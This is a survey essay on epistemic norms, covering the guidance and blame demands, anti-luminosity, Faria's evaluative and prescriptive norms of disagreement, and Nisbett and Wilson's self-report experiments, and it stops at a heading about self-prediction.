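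According to the **blame demand**, nobody should be able to violate a norm blamelessly. W. D. Ross thought the very idea of an obligation suggests that people who fail to meet it deserve blame. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, narrows this demand because someone who cannot understand a norm, or has never heard of it, may have an excuse. In her version, a competent person who knows a norm and violates it is always blameworthy.

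Internalists have used both demands to argue for their view. A reliabilist might propose that people should hold a belief only if it came from a reliable process. Someone with misleading evidence about her own reliability cannot use this norm, and she may break it through no fault of her own. An internalist can instead offer her a norm about her own mind, such as "believe only what is probable on your evidence". If she can always tell what her evidence makes probable, she can always use this norm and has no excuse for breaking it.

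### Why no norm meets either demand

Srinivasan denies that any condition is transparent, meaning that people can always tell whether it holds. If she is right, no norm is operationalizable, or "lucid" in her vocabulary. People cannot always tell what is probable on their evidence, so they cannot always tell whether they are following the internalist's norm, and the reliabilist's norm has the same fault.

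Whether this matters for the guidance demand depends on what guidance is. If a norm guides people only when they can always tell what it requires, no norm guides anyone. But the ordinary idea of guidance is less strict. Srinivasan gives the example of a Passover rule to set one place for each guest who will come, plus one. The host may not know how many guests will come, because someone might fail to turn up. But she usually does know, so it would be odd to say that the rule cannot guide her. The reliabilist's norm can guide people in the same way, because they often know that their eyesight is reliable.

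An internalist could ask for something in between, that a norm be usable in the situations where people need guidance. Reliabilism seems to do badly by this standard, because people mostly look for guidance when their evidence is poor or misleading, which is when they cannot tell whether they are reliable. Srinivasan doubts that guidance requires even this much. She imagines a rule that someone with a lottery ticket should buy a Ferrari today if and only if the ticket will win tomorrow. A ticket holder is never in a position to know what this rule requires. But she knows that her ticket will probably lose, and so that she will probably comply if she doesn't buy the car, so the rule seems able to guide her.

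Internalists who appeal to guidance therefore face a dilemma. A strict standard excludes their own norms, and a loose one admits their rivals' norms.

For the blame demand, Srinivasan uses the case of Fred, who knows that he ought to give his money to whichever of two charities is more effective. He researches them thoroughly, but his evidence misleadingly favours charity B, so he gives to B although A is more effective. It seems wrong to blame him, because he controlled which charity he gave to but not whether giving to it would violate the norm.

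An internalist might say that Fred followed the correct norm, which is to give to the charity that is *probably* more effective on one's evidence. But people can violate this norm blamelessly too. Suppose Fred's evidence at first favours A, and he then reads a long series of reports that each very slightly favour B. At some point his evidence still favours A, but he is not in a position to know that it does. If he thinks as carefully as he can, concludes that the evidence now favours B, and gives to B, he violates the internalist's norm but deserves no more blame than before.

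The general argument has four steps:

1. For any norm, there is a possible situation in which a competent person who knows the norm is not in a position to know what it requires of her.
2. In such a situation she can try her best to comply and still fail through bad luck.
3. A person who tries her best and fails only through bad luck is not blameworthy.
4. So a competent person who knows a norm can violate it blamelessly, whatever the norm is.

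The norm "do something if and only if you would be blameworthy for not doing it" is an apparent exception, because anyone who violates it is blameworthy by definition. Srinivasan replies that the violator is to blame for breaking some other norm, the one that made the omission blameworthy.

If the argument succeeds, internalists can no longer object to a rival norm, as they often do, simply because it sometimes fails to guide people or because people can violate it blamelessly, since the same is true of their own norms. Anyone who insists that a norm must always guide people, or that people can never violate it blamelessly, has to conclude that there are no norms. This does not refute internalism, because mentalists, the internalists who require only that whatever justifies a belief be a mental state, never relied on the objection.

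### Bradley's weaker form of access

Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, accepts Williamson's conclusion but still defends accessibilism, the view that only mental states people have access to can justify their beliefs. Bradley defines having access to a state as being in a position to know by reflection alone that one is in it.

Bradley replies that accessibilists need only the claim that in every situation, some internalist norm or other can guide people. Srinivasan's argument leaves this claim open, because it shows only that no single internalist norm can guide people in every situation. Similarly, every mountain may have been climbed by someone even if no one has climbed them all.

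He illustrates it with a toy norm that people who are cold ought to dance. A woman who is only just cold cannot use this norm, because she is not in a position to know that she is cold. But she may know that she is not hot, so she can use a weaker norm, such as the norm that people who are not hot are permitted to dance. When she is colder and knows it, she can use the original norm.

The usable norm may not lead the woman to do what she ought to do. When she is barely cold, the original norm requires her to dance, but the usable one only permits it. If she stays in her chair, she complies with the only norm she can apply but violates the original. Ana, the diner whose correct share of the bill was $43, also has some rules she can always apply, such as "if you are unsure of a sum, you may do it again", but they do not settle whether she should keep her answer when Ben disagrees.

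Bradley also makes a bolder proposal, which he calls the **Uber-norm**. It is a single norm with a clause for every possible body of accessible evidence. A person ought to do one thing if the strongest evidence she knows she has is C, another if it is D, and so on. Some clause always applies to her, because one covers people who know nothing.

The obvious objection to the Uber-norm is that the person it binds may not be able to tell which clause applies. Suppose it requires her to dance if the strongest thing she knows about her sensations is that she is cold, and to fetch a coat if the strongest thing she knows is that she is *very* cold. She might know that she is very cold without being in a position to know that she knows it. She then ought to fetch a coat, but she cannot work this out from the norm.

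Bradley answers that she needs to know that she is very cold, but not to know that she knows it. People can respond to a rule without being able to identify it, as speakers do when they follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Huckleberry Finn does not turn in an escaped slave, although he believes he should, and Bradley thinks he is responding to moral rules he knows only implicitly. If the woman reliably fetches a coat whenever she knows that she is very cold, Bradley would count this as guidance.

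Bradley gives a similar answer to an objection from Ralph Wedgwood. If having access to a reason is part of what makes a belief rational, then accessibilism seems to require access to the fact that one has access, and so on without end. Bradley replies that a person needs access to the reason but not to the fact that she has access to it, so the regress does not start.

This makes accessibilism consistent with Williamson's conclusion but does not restore its advantage over externalism. If reliable responsiveness is enough for guidance, externalist norms can guide people too. The birdwatcher who cannot explain how she names warblers still responds reliably to the birds. Bradley suggests that some states are privileged because they are well integrated with the rest of the agent, especially with the systems that control her movements. His example is a person who can only say that a pointer is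 between 52 and 54 but reaches straight for 53 when she tries to grab it. Yet the pointer's position is a fact about the outside world, so the example suggests that people can be well attuned to external facts too.

An externalist can also write her own Uber-norm. Bradley's version works because there is always some strongest body of evidence that a person knows she has. That remains true if her evidence includes everything she knows about the world, as Williamson holds. Even a brain in a vat, which knows almost nothing about its surroundings, would fall under the clause for whatever it does know. So an Uber-norm can apply to everyone without restricting evidence to the mind.

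Bradley expects a similar defence to work for the blame demand, but he does not develop one, and it is hard to see how it would work. The woman who cannot tell whether she knows that she is very cold might dance when she ought to fetch a coat, and nobody should blame her. Bradley also concedes in a footnote that his replies fit mentalism better than accessibilism. This seems right, because if people need not be able to tell which clause applies to them, it is harder to explain why they need access to their evidence.

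### Whether guidance should count in choosing a theory

Hughes, in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, goes further than Srinivasan, arguing that guidance has no role in choosing between theories about the most general norms of belief. His test case is his own view, dilemmism, which seems to offer very little guidance. It holds that people ought to believe only truths and also ought to be rational, even when they cannot do both.

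Hughes imagines thieves who steal a Brueghel painting, unaware that the police have already replaced it with a replica. It is rational for them to believe that they have a Brueghel, but the belief is false. According to dilemmism, they ought to believe that they have one and also ought not to believe it. If the demand that norms give guidance cannot rule out dilemmism, it can hardly rule out more moderate competitors.

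On a strict standard, a theory guides people only if they can always do what it requires *because* it requires it. No theory meets this standard, because people would always have to know what the theory requires. On a looser standard, a norm guides someone if her belief manifests a disposition to comply with it. The thieves would normally believe that they had a Brueghel only if they did have one, so the truth norm guides them even though they violate it. The rationality norm guides them too. Dilemmism therefore meets the looser standard, as does every other reasonable theory.

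Internalists could respond that guidance comes in degrees, and that a theory is better if people can use it more often. Srinivasan allows this argument as long as they treat guidance as one merit among others, like simplicity. But she points out that they cannot assume their own norms are easier to use. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people often know their surroundings better than their own minds. If he is right, norms about the outside world may be easier to use, and settling the question requires evidence about people.

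Hughes doubts that anyone could compare how often people can use different norms. He argues that being rational may not be easier than being right, because people are prone to confirmation bias, hindsight bias and many other biases that they cannot detect by introspection. Since people have an enormous number of background beliefs, he expects them to violate the rationality norm constantly without being able to tell. He adds that the most general norms apply to every possible believer, including an imaginary man called Blixa, who has all of these biases and cannot detect any of them by introspection. There are infinitely many possible people like Blixa, and Hughes cannot see how anyone would count the occasions on which they could use each norm.

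Hughes is persuasive about how often people are irrational without noticing, but his appeal to every possible believer is weaker. Someone choosing a rule for a particular group does not have to consider everyone who could exist. For example, a hospital might want a rule for staff who disagree about a dose. When both people are sure of themselves, "stop and read the chart again together" is much easier to apply than "follow whoever knows the dose." Hughes accepts that guidance can matter for local norms like this. But the hospital's reason for adopting its rule is no reason to think that a nurse who had read the chart correctly ought to have doubted that reading.

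Fantl (2023), in *Guidance and mainstream epistemology*, argues that general theories of knowledge can themselves guide people. He compares the advice to stop investigating a question once you know the answer with the advice to stop pumping up a bicycle tyre once it is full. The tyre advice helps anyone who can recognise a full tyre. Pressing the tyre with a thumb gives a rough idea, and a pressure gauge gives a better one if the rider knows what reading counts as full. Similarly, people often have a rough sense of whether they know something, and a theory of what knowledge requires could make that sense more exact.

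Fantl applies this to disagreement. Suppose a woman refuses to read an article against mask mandates, saying she already knows that masks are effective. Her friend replies that she can't know this without reading the article. Whether she should read it depends on who is right, so it would help her to find out how much evidence knowledge requires. If Fantl is right, a norm stated in terms of knowledge, such as KDN, can give people some guidance, and philosophers might be able to help it give more.

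In many disputes the gain would be small. A better theory of knowledge would not help Ben find the mistake in his addition, but he can usually apply the Equal Weight View without finding it. So some norms guide ordinary people better than others in ordinary disputes. A conciliationist can count this in favour of her view, though Hughes would deny that it makes the view more likely to be true.

### Violating a norm and deserving blame

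Fred did not do what he ought to have done, but he does not deserve blame for it. *Excuse Validation* describes how critics in the debate about assertion overlook this possibility. They argue that a speaker who says something false but well supported is not blameworthy, so she has probably not broken any rule. If Srinivasan is right, this inference is unreliable for every rule, because people can break any rule blamelessly.

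Some philosophers suspect that defenders of norms now appeal to excuses too readily. Whenever a norm gives an implausible verdict about a careful person, its defender can say that the person violated the norm but has an excuse. An abstract for a talk at the University of Michigan lists Srinivasan and Hawthorne among the philosophers who use the distinction between justification and excuse to diagnose mistakes in epistemology, and calls this strategy too quick.

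The worry is reasonable, because the same defence would protect absurd norms. Someone who does not buy a Ferrari and then wins the lottery has violated the Ferrari norm, and she too has an excellent excuse, but her excuse is no reason to accept the norm. An excuse can explain why a correct norm seems to give the wrong verdict, but the defender needs some other reason to think the norm is correct.

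Ignorance might also seem to excuse too much. A man who has forgotten his promise to pick up a friend from the airport is not in a position to know that he should go, yet the friend is entitled to blame him. Srinivasan answers that the man is to blame if he was negligent, like the driver who never looks at his speedometer, but not if he forgot because of a blow to the head.

A harder case involves a doctor with three drugs. One will certainly give the patient some relief. Of the other two, one will cure him and one will kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. She sensibly gives him the safe drug. But she knows that one of the others would have a better result, so if the norm is to give the best drug, she knowingly violates it. She cannot say that she tried to comply and was unlucky. Many philosophers conclude that she did what she ought to do, and that the norm is wrong.

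The right-reasons view of disagreement faces a similar problem. Suppose Ana and Ben know that one of them is right about the bill, and therefore that the original evidence supports only one of their figures, $43 or $45. If they treat the two as equally likely until they can check, they know that they are not believing what the evidence supports. Yet this seems sensible, and it isn't a failed attempt to follow the norm. Srinivasan says she is unsure what to make of cases like the doctor's. She sets them aside because her argument only requires that people can sometimes violate a norm through bad luck, but a defender of the right-reasons view can't set them aside.

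Excuses also fail to distinguish between people who are blameless for different reasons. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love, and they invent elaborate explanations for any evidence against it. Hughes points out that they are not to blame for these beliefs, which are still plainly irrational. Fred is not to blame either, but he handled his evidence well. Saying only that both have an excuse leaves out what Fred did right, and including it requires a further standard that Fred meets and the person with the delusion does not. That standard could not satisfy the blame demand, because the person with the delusion violates it blamelessly.

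## Norms that judge dispositions and improvement

Some knowledge-first philosophers judge a belief twice, which is one way to give Fred the credit that an excuse doesn't give him. They ask whether the belief is knowledge and, separately, whether it comes from a good disposition, meaning a tendency to form or keep beliefs in ways that usually lead to knowledge.

### Knowing unreasonably

According to Faria, Williamson derives a standard for judging people from the knowledge norm of belief, namely that they ought to manifest dispositions conducive to knowledge. A rule about what to do usually comes with a rule about what sort of person to be. For example, someone who thinks people ought to tell the truth will also think they ought to be honest. A person can follow one of these rules while breaking the other, since an honest person may say something false by mistake, and a liar may tell the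 truth because he has his facts wrong.

The standard is demanding, but it has limits. *Ambiguous Rationality* describes how people judge an act by whether a rational agent would do it, and warns against idealising that agent too far. A perfectly rational mathematician in 1900 would have constructed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem instantly, but it would not have been rational for the actual mathematicians of 1900 to believe the theorem, since they had no proof.

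Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010) that someone can know something while manifesting a bad disposition. Faria presents her argument with the case of Suzy, who sees a red wall and comes to know that it is red. A highly reliable authority then tells her that a red light is shining on it, which would make even a white wall look red. Suppose the authority is wrong, and Suzy goes on believing that the wall is red because it looks red. The warning has not changed the wall, the light or her eyesight, so her belief seems as safe as before. If so, she still knows it is red. But her knowledge is unreasonable, because people who ignore such warnings usually end up with false beliefs.

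A critic could object that Suzy's way of believing changed after the warning, from trusting her eyes to trusting her eyes *while ignoring a good warning*. In similar cases the warning is correct, and someone who believes in this way is wrong about the wall, so Suzy's belief is no longer safe. The safety requirement does not settle this dispute, because it does not specify how finely to distinguish ways of forming beliefs.

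Faria sides with Lasonen-Aarnio and concludes that knowledge can survive disagreement. Some disagreement is not evidence of ignorance, for instance when an expert hears a layperson deny something in her field. And people can know something even when their own evidence makes it probable that they don't, as the unconfident examinee does.

### Faria's two norms

Faria borrows a distinction from Conor McHugh and others between evaluative norms, which are about what is good, and prescriptive norms, which are about what someone ought to do. For example, a good school is a safe school, and the school board ought to hire safety monitors to make safety likely. If the monitors turn out to be negligent, the board has done what it ought to do but the school is not safe. Or the board may hire nobody, and the school may be safe anyway because the teachers work overtime to watch the pupils.

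For disagreement, Faria proposes one norm of each kind:

- **Evaluative norm:** Holding firm in a belief is good if and only if one knows that it is true.
- **Prescriptive norm:** One must hold firm if and only if one has good cognitive dispositions in believing as one does, meaning dispositions that tend to produce knowledge in normal cases.

A normal case is one that is not deviant for the person and is very similar to the actual case in both the type of situation and the disposition. By this test, ordinary perception is a good disposition, while wishful thinking and ignoring experts are bad ones. A person with a bad disposition should move towards the other party's view if that party has better dispositions. If the parties' dispositions are equally bad and neither party knows, both should suspend judgment, as KDN also requires.

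Faria wants the prescriptive norm to make knowledge likely, to be informative about what to do, and to generally fit with who deserves praise and blame. He thinks a plain knowledge norm does worse on these counts. Suppose two brains in vats receive deceptive experiences and disagree, and only one formed its belief carefully. Neither has knowledge, so a plain knowledge norm requires both to give up their beliefs. Faria thinks the careful brain deserves something better than an excuse. It meets his prescriptive norm because its dispositions would produce knowledge in normal cases.

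He also prefers his norm to the rule that one should hold firm if and only if one probably knows, because he thinks a brain in a vat probably does not know. Whether the brain probably knows depends on what the probability is relative to. A defender of the rival rule could say that the brain has no evidence that anything is wrong, so on its evidence it probably does know.

### The theorem and the sum

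Williamson gives the main test case in *Epistemological Ambivalence*. A competent mathematician has just proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished senior colleagues tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy, and she cannot quite follow their explanations. In fact the proof is valid, and the only mistake is in their objections. She feels torn between her clear sense of how the proof works and her colleagues' expertise.

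In Faria's version, she ignores the objections. If she still knows the theorem, holding firm is good by the evaluative norm. But she violates the prescriptive norm, because mathematicians who ignore experts in situations like this usually don't end up with knowledge. Imagine 100 mathematicians whose proofs look valid to them but are rejected by senior colleagues. If the colleagues are right about 90 of the proofs, holding firm preserves knowledge in 10 cases and leaves 90 people relying on a fallacy. Each of the 100 has a clear sense of how her proof works, so this sense doesn't help her tell which group she is in.

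Real mathematicians can be in this position. De Toffoli (2020) uses Andrew Wiles to illustrate that even experts cannot always tell a correct proof from a flawed one. In 1993 Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had a gap, which took him about a year to repair.

Faria considers a different diagnosis, drawn from Ernest Sosa's work. Perhaps a person who wants first-hand knowledge may ignore criticism, even from well-qualified people, because she is trying to see the truth for herself. Faria answers that the mathematician wants to share her result with other mathematicians, so their objections are relevant. This answer is incomplete, because the objections would be just as likely to be right if she did not intend to publish.

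Faria's norms both favor holding firm in Lackey's case of the colleague who denies that two and two make four. Holding firm is good because the person who accepts the sum knows it. She must also hold firm, because people who dismiss a denial of such an elementary sum nearly always keep knowledge by doing so. Unlike Lackey's explanation of the same verdict, Faria's norm does not require her to know anything about her own condition, as long as her disposition is in fact good.

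| Case | Is holding firm good? | Must the person hold firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician with a valid proof | Yes, if she still knows | No |
| Colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Ana, with the correct share of the bill | Yes, if she still knows | No |
| Careful brain in a vat | No | Yes |

So the prescriptive norm sides with the conciliationist about the bill and with the steadfast thinker about the simplest arithmetic.

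### Improving one's position or holding firm

Faria's prescriptive norm judges how a person came to have a belief. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion judge the belief itself, by whether it is true, justified or known. They point out that when two people disagree about whether something is so, their beliefs can't be alike in all these respects, since only one of them can be right. This holds for any two people, whether they are peers, an expert and a novice, or something in between.

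Under one proposed norm, a person should move towards the other party's view because of the disagreement if and only if she would then have a better attitude than she has now, where "better" means closer to the goal of inquiry. Otherwise she should hold firm. The norm doesn't specify whether that goal is truth, knowledge or justified belief, so philosophers who disagree about the goal can each rank attitudes in their own way. The norm covers only her response to the disagreement, and other evidence may change what she should believe overall.

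The comparison uses the attitude she has *after* discovering the disagreement, because the discovery may already have changed her attitude. Suppose a man correctly believes that he has a cold. If a friend says it sounds like pneumonia, he may become slightly less confident but still be better placed than his friend. If his doctor says it, he may reasonably suspend judgment and go to the hospital, and it is then much less clear that he is better placed than the doctor.

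Improvement is also measured against a person's own earlier attitude, not the other party's. Suppose a woman has a false belief about a chemical formula, and a three-year-old has a true belief about it with somewhat better justification. If she took his word for it, she would have only a small child's testimony to go on, and her belief would be *less* justified than before. If the goal is justified belief, she should therefore hold firm. If the goal is simply truth, she should believe the child, and Broncano-Berrocal and Simion accept this result.

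One suggested ranking, for philosophers who put knowledge first, has knowledge at the top, followed by true belief, confidence that rests on evidence but falls short of belief, suspended judgment, and finally false belief. With this ranking, the improvement norm gives a different result from KDN when a climate-change denier talks to someone who knows better. Suppose the denier cannot bring herself to believe fully that the climate is changing, but could become somewhat confident of it on good evidence. She cannot gain knowledge, so KDN requires her to suspend judgment. The improvement norm requires her to become more confident, which seems better.

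On the same ranking, the mathematician should hold firm if she still believes that her proof is valid, because true belief ranks above suspended judgment even if the objections have destroyed her knowledge. But a second mathematician, whose proof seems just as convincing to her but contains a fallacy, should give up her belief that it is valid. If the goal were justified belief alone, both would probably have to yield. So the norm doesn't determine what the mathematician should do until someone specifies a goal, and on the most natural knowledge-first ranking, the answer depends on whether her proof is valid, which she cannot tell.

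Broncano-Berrocal and Simion accept that people cannot always tell what the norm they propose requires, but they claim that it is more informative than KDN. If knowledge is the goal, they say, telling people to believe only what they know is like telling a would-be biologist to become a biologist, when "go to biology school" would be more useful. But their own norm seems open to the same complaint. Telling someone who wants good beliefs to "move to a better belief" is hardly more informative than telling someone who wants to drive safely to "drive more safely". The ranking specifies which beliefs are better, but the mathematician would still have to work out whether her proof is valid.

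### Conflicts as real dilemmas

Faria avoids a conflict between his two norms by denying that the evaluative one is prescriptive. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, accepts the conflict. The thieves with the replica Brueghel are in what he calls an epistemic dilemma, because they do something wrong whatever they believe. He keeps both the truth norm and the rationality norm because neither seems optional. Something is badly wrong with a belief that one knows to be false or knows to be irrational.

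The mathematician's situation is less simple because the norm "believe only what you know" permits her to believe her theorem but doesn't require it. She could satisfy both that norm and rationality by suspending judgment. She faces a dilemma only if some norm *requires* her to keep what she knows. KDN does, if she would still know the theorem after sticking to it. Hughes reports that Hawthorne and Srinivasan tentatively consider a "two-state solution" for such cases, on which KDN and rationality make separate and conflicting demands. A dilemmist could say that she ought to hold firm because she would still know the theorem, and also ought to yield because that is the rational response. Hughes only sketches this view, and he worries that it will too often fail to guide people if the two demands conflict in very many disagreements.

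Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, attacks the distinction between evaluative and prescriptive norms that Faria relies on. Hughes argues that when people can ensure that something meets an evaluative norm, they ought to do so. If a good knife is sharp, knife-makers ought to make their knives sharp, and if a good hospital is clean, its staff ought to keep it clean. Likewise, if a good belief is one that amounts to knowledge, people ought to believe only what they know, so the knowledge norm is prescriptive too.

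This argument depends on what counts as having the power to do something. In one sense a bank clerk has the power to open any combination safe, since his fingers can make the right turns. But nobody would say he ought to open a safe if he has never learned its combination. The thieves have the power to avoid a false belief in the same weak sense. A knife-maker can test a knife's edge, but the thieves have no reason to test the painting. Faria could therefore accept Hughes's principle when people can tell how to meet the evaluative norm, and reject it for the supposed dilemmas.

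Hughes also objects to the idea that prescriptive norms exist to encourage good conduct. Lobsters need dispositions that tend to produce knowledge of their surroundings, but issuing prescriptions to a lobster is useless. If lobsters still ought to have such dispositions, a norm can be prescriptive even when it cannot encourage anyone. Faria might reply that these dispositions are good for lobsters, but that it isn't true that lobsters ought to have them.

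Faria answers the dilemmist directly by giving his prescriptive norm priority when the question is what to do. He adds that dilemmas do not guide action, but this is a weak objection if Hughes and Srinivasan are right about the guidance demand. Hughes doubts that dividing "ought" into different senses can remove a conflict. He imagines a game in which players must wear a hat on Mondays and must not wear one on even-numbered dates. On Monday the 2nd they face a dilemma, and giving each rule its own word for "ought" would not help them. The comparison is unfair to Faria, however, because both rules of the game tell players what to do, and Faria denies that his evaluative norm does this.

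Daniel Greco objects to epistemic dilemmas in general. He thinks that in a true dilemma, there should be something to hold against a person whatever she does. For beliefs, this would mean trusting her less as a source of information. Hughes admits that nobody should trust the thieves less because they mistook a perfect replica for the original, but he denies that loss of trust is the right test. He imagines a creature so solitary and strange that no one could trust or distrust it, and thinks the norms of knowledge and rationality would still apply to it.

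In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks develops a position between Faria's and Hughes's. He considers people whose evidence misleads them about what it supports, so that two plausible requirements of rationality conflict, and he develops the view that these requirements are ideals rather than strict rules. In defeasible logic, a conclusion holds by default but further information can override it. On a view of this kind, the mathematician's valid proof and her colleagues' testimony each support a default, and failing to live up to one ideal need not mean that she has broken a strict rule. This is an attractive description of why she feels torn, but it leaves open which default she should follow.

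### Can people tell which dispositions they have?

Having a good disposition is not transparent, because people can gain and lose dispositions gradually. If it were, Faria's prescriptive norm would have a clear advantage over KDN. Suppose that early in her career the mathematician ignores an objection only when she can explain what is wrong with it. Each week she becomes very slightly more dismissive, and after forty years she ignores everyone. At some point her disposition is still good but will not be a week later. She is not then in a position to know that it is good, for the same reason as in the case of Ana's months of lost sleep.

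The difficulty also arises outside borderline cases. Hughes describes a man called Jamie, whose inflated opinion of his own looks makes neutral expressions on women's faces look flirtatious to him. Suppose a friend tells him that a woman was only being polite. Jamie's disposition to trust what he sees in such cases is bad, so Faria's norm does not allow him to hold firm. But it seems to Jamie that he is relying on ordinary perception, which is a good disposition. Hughes points out that Jamie would not do well by ignoring his experiences either. He could give no reason for doing so, and someone who ignores his experiences for no reason will miss a great deal that is really there.

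Faria accepts that his norm can't be fully operationalized, but thinks it is more informative than a knowledge norm because people can try to be open-minded, follow the evidence and consider objections. This is good advice for becoming a better thinker, but the norm makes the right response to a dispute depend on the dispositions a person has now. A mathematician who has taken this advice and considered all the objections with an open mind, but still can't follow them, does not yet know whether to hold firm.

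One practical advantage of dispositions is that people can track them over time. Someone who writes down her disputes and later checks who was right can learn how often she was correct when she ignored her colleagues. This record won't show whether she has knowledge in today's dispute, but it is good evidence about her disposition. Collecting it takes time and new evidence, so it does not put her in a position to know what the norm requires while she is still arguing.

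### Choosing the normal cases

Faria's verdicts also depend on how one describes the disposition. The mathematician is both ignoring experts whose objections she cannot follow, which usually goes badly, and trusting a proof that she has checked carefully, which usually goes well. Faria needs a reason to prefer the first description. The argument about Suzy had the same problem, since she was both trusting her eyes and ignoring a warning. A natural suggestion is to use the most specific description that the person herself could recognise. The mathematician would then count as trusting a checked proof that experts have rejected, which supports Faria's verdict. But what a person could recognise can itself change gradually.

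The choice of normal cases raises a similar problem. Suppose the senior colleagues in the mathematician's department reject nearly every good proof by a younger colleague. Ignoring the senior colleagues is a good disposition if the normal cases are the usual ones in her department, but a bad one if they are the usual ones in mathematics as a whole. Normal cases are not deviant relative to the person in question, which suggests using her department. However, a brain that has always been in a vat has had only deceptive experiences, and Faria still counts its perceptual dispositions as good because they *would* work in normal cases. So "normal" cannot simply mean usual for that person, and Faria gives no general rule for what else it means.

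Some people have never had the chance to develop good dispositions. Faria discusses a farmer in an isolated community who wants to know when to sow his crops. Following local tradition, he sacrifices a goat, buries it in a sacred place, and sits outside his house until it rains. He then walks back to the burial place. By tradition, it is time to sow if the sun is shining when he arrives. He carries out every step flawlessly and concludes that he should sow.

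Faria says that the farmer is blameless for violating the prescriptive norm, but he also suggests that the norm applies only in communities where people can develop good dispositions. These answers do not fit together well, because if the norm does not apply to the farmer, he has not violated it and needs no excuse. If it does apply, Faria can allow that the farmer violates it blamelessly, since Faria claims only that his norm fits with praise and blame in general. But the farmer's excuse is then as uninformative as Fred's, because it leaves out the difference between him and a careless neighbour who performs the same ritual badly.

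Suppose an agronomist visits and tells the farmer that it is too early to sow. She is right, and her methods are far better than his. If the prescriptive norm applies to him, he should move towards her view. The improvement norm also requires this, as long as taking her word would give him a better belief. Yet by every method he has learned, she seems not to understand farming. If Faria's norm applies only in more fortunate communities, it doesn't determine what he should do in this dispute, even though he will lose his crop if he holds firm.

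## What experiments show about self-access in people and language models

The norms discussed so far all require people to detect something, usually about themselves, such as how well justified a belief is or which disposition produced it. The anti-luminosity argument implies that they will sometimes fail near a boundary. Experiments are needed to find out how often they fail elsewhere.

Self-access is the ability to know one's own states and grounds by a route outsiders lack. Accurate self-reports aren't enough to show it. A man who sees his flushed face in a mirror may correctly conclude that he is embarrassed, but anyone else in the room could have worked it out the same way. Researchers therefore have to check whether people do better than an outsider who has the same public evidence. Psychologists ran this comparison on people in the 1970s, and other researchers now run it on language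 models.

### People's reports of their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to influence their answers to later questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was expected to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cases, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

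When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. This is poor evidence of partial self-access, because the reports did not match the pairs' probable influence on individual answers. For some expected answers, no students reported an influence, and for others, many more reported one than the pairs had probably influenced, with the ratio ranging from 0 to 244 percent.

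In another study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a choice mostly ask themselves what would plausibly cause a choice like that. People would then cite something like a better knit and overlook position, because position doesn't seem a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

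This would also explain why people report influences that don't exist. Students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that included a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86 percent of them said this passage increased the scene's emotional impact. Students whose version left it out found the scene just as moving.

The comparison with outsiders comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the same paper reports. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged how intelligent, sympathetic, flexible and likeable she was. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Separate observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such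 facts would influence these judgments. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were very accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence. But the observers' guesses matched the true effects just as well, at 0.98, so the participants' accuracy is no evidence of self-access. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

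These studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly. A student who said his mother used Tide may have named a real cause, if the word pair would not have influenced him otherwise. The job applicant experiment compares group averages, so it could miss a participant who correctly sensed that the coffee had affected her more than it affected most people.

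The questions also came after the judgment was over. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports should again become a rich source of data about thinking. The two positions are easier to reconcile if people can report the intermediate results of their thinking but not the processes that produce them. For example, Ana could say that she divided the $215 restaurant bill by 5 to get her $43 share, even if she had no idea how the answer came to her.

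In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to test how people explain their choices. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. People missed most of these swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. This effect, known as choice blindness, may partly reflect poor memory for similar faces. But these explanations can't have been reports of what caused the original choice.

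In an older experiment by Goethals and Reckman, as Nisbett and Wilson describe it, high-school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed the issue in groups of four. Three students in each group agreed with each other, and the fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average, having opposed busing all along, even though they knew the researchers could check. No student said that the discussion had changed his or her mind. People who can't tell that they have yielded in a disagreement will have trouble telling whether they have followed a norm that requires them to hold firm.

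These experiments don't show that people are ignorant of their current beliefs, so they don't refute De Rizzo's view that people can always tell what they believe. The shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen, and the students could state their new opinions on busing. The experiments are a problem for norms that depend on the grounds of a belief, such as Lackey's, because people seem to identify their grounds largely by guessing what would be plausible.

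### Predicting oneself and predicting a copy

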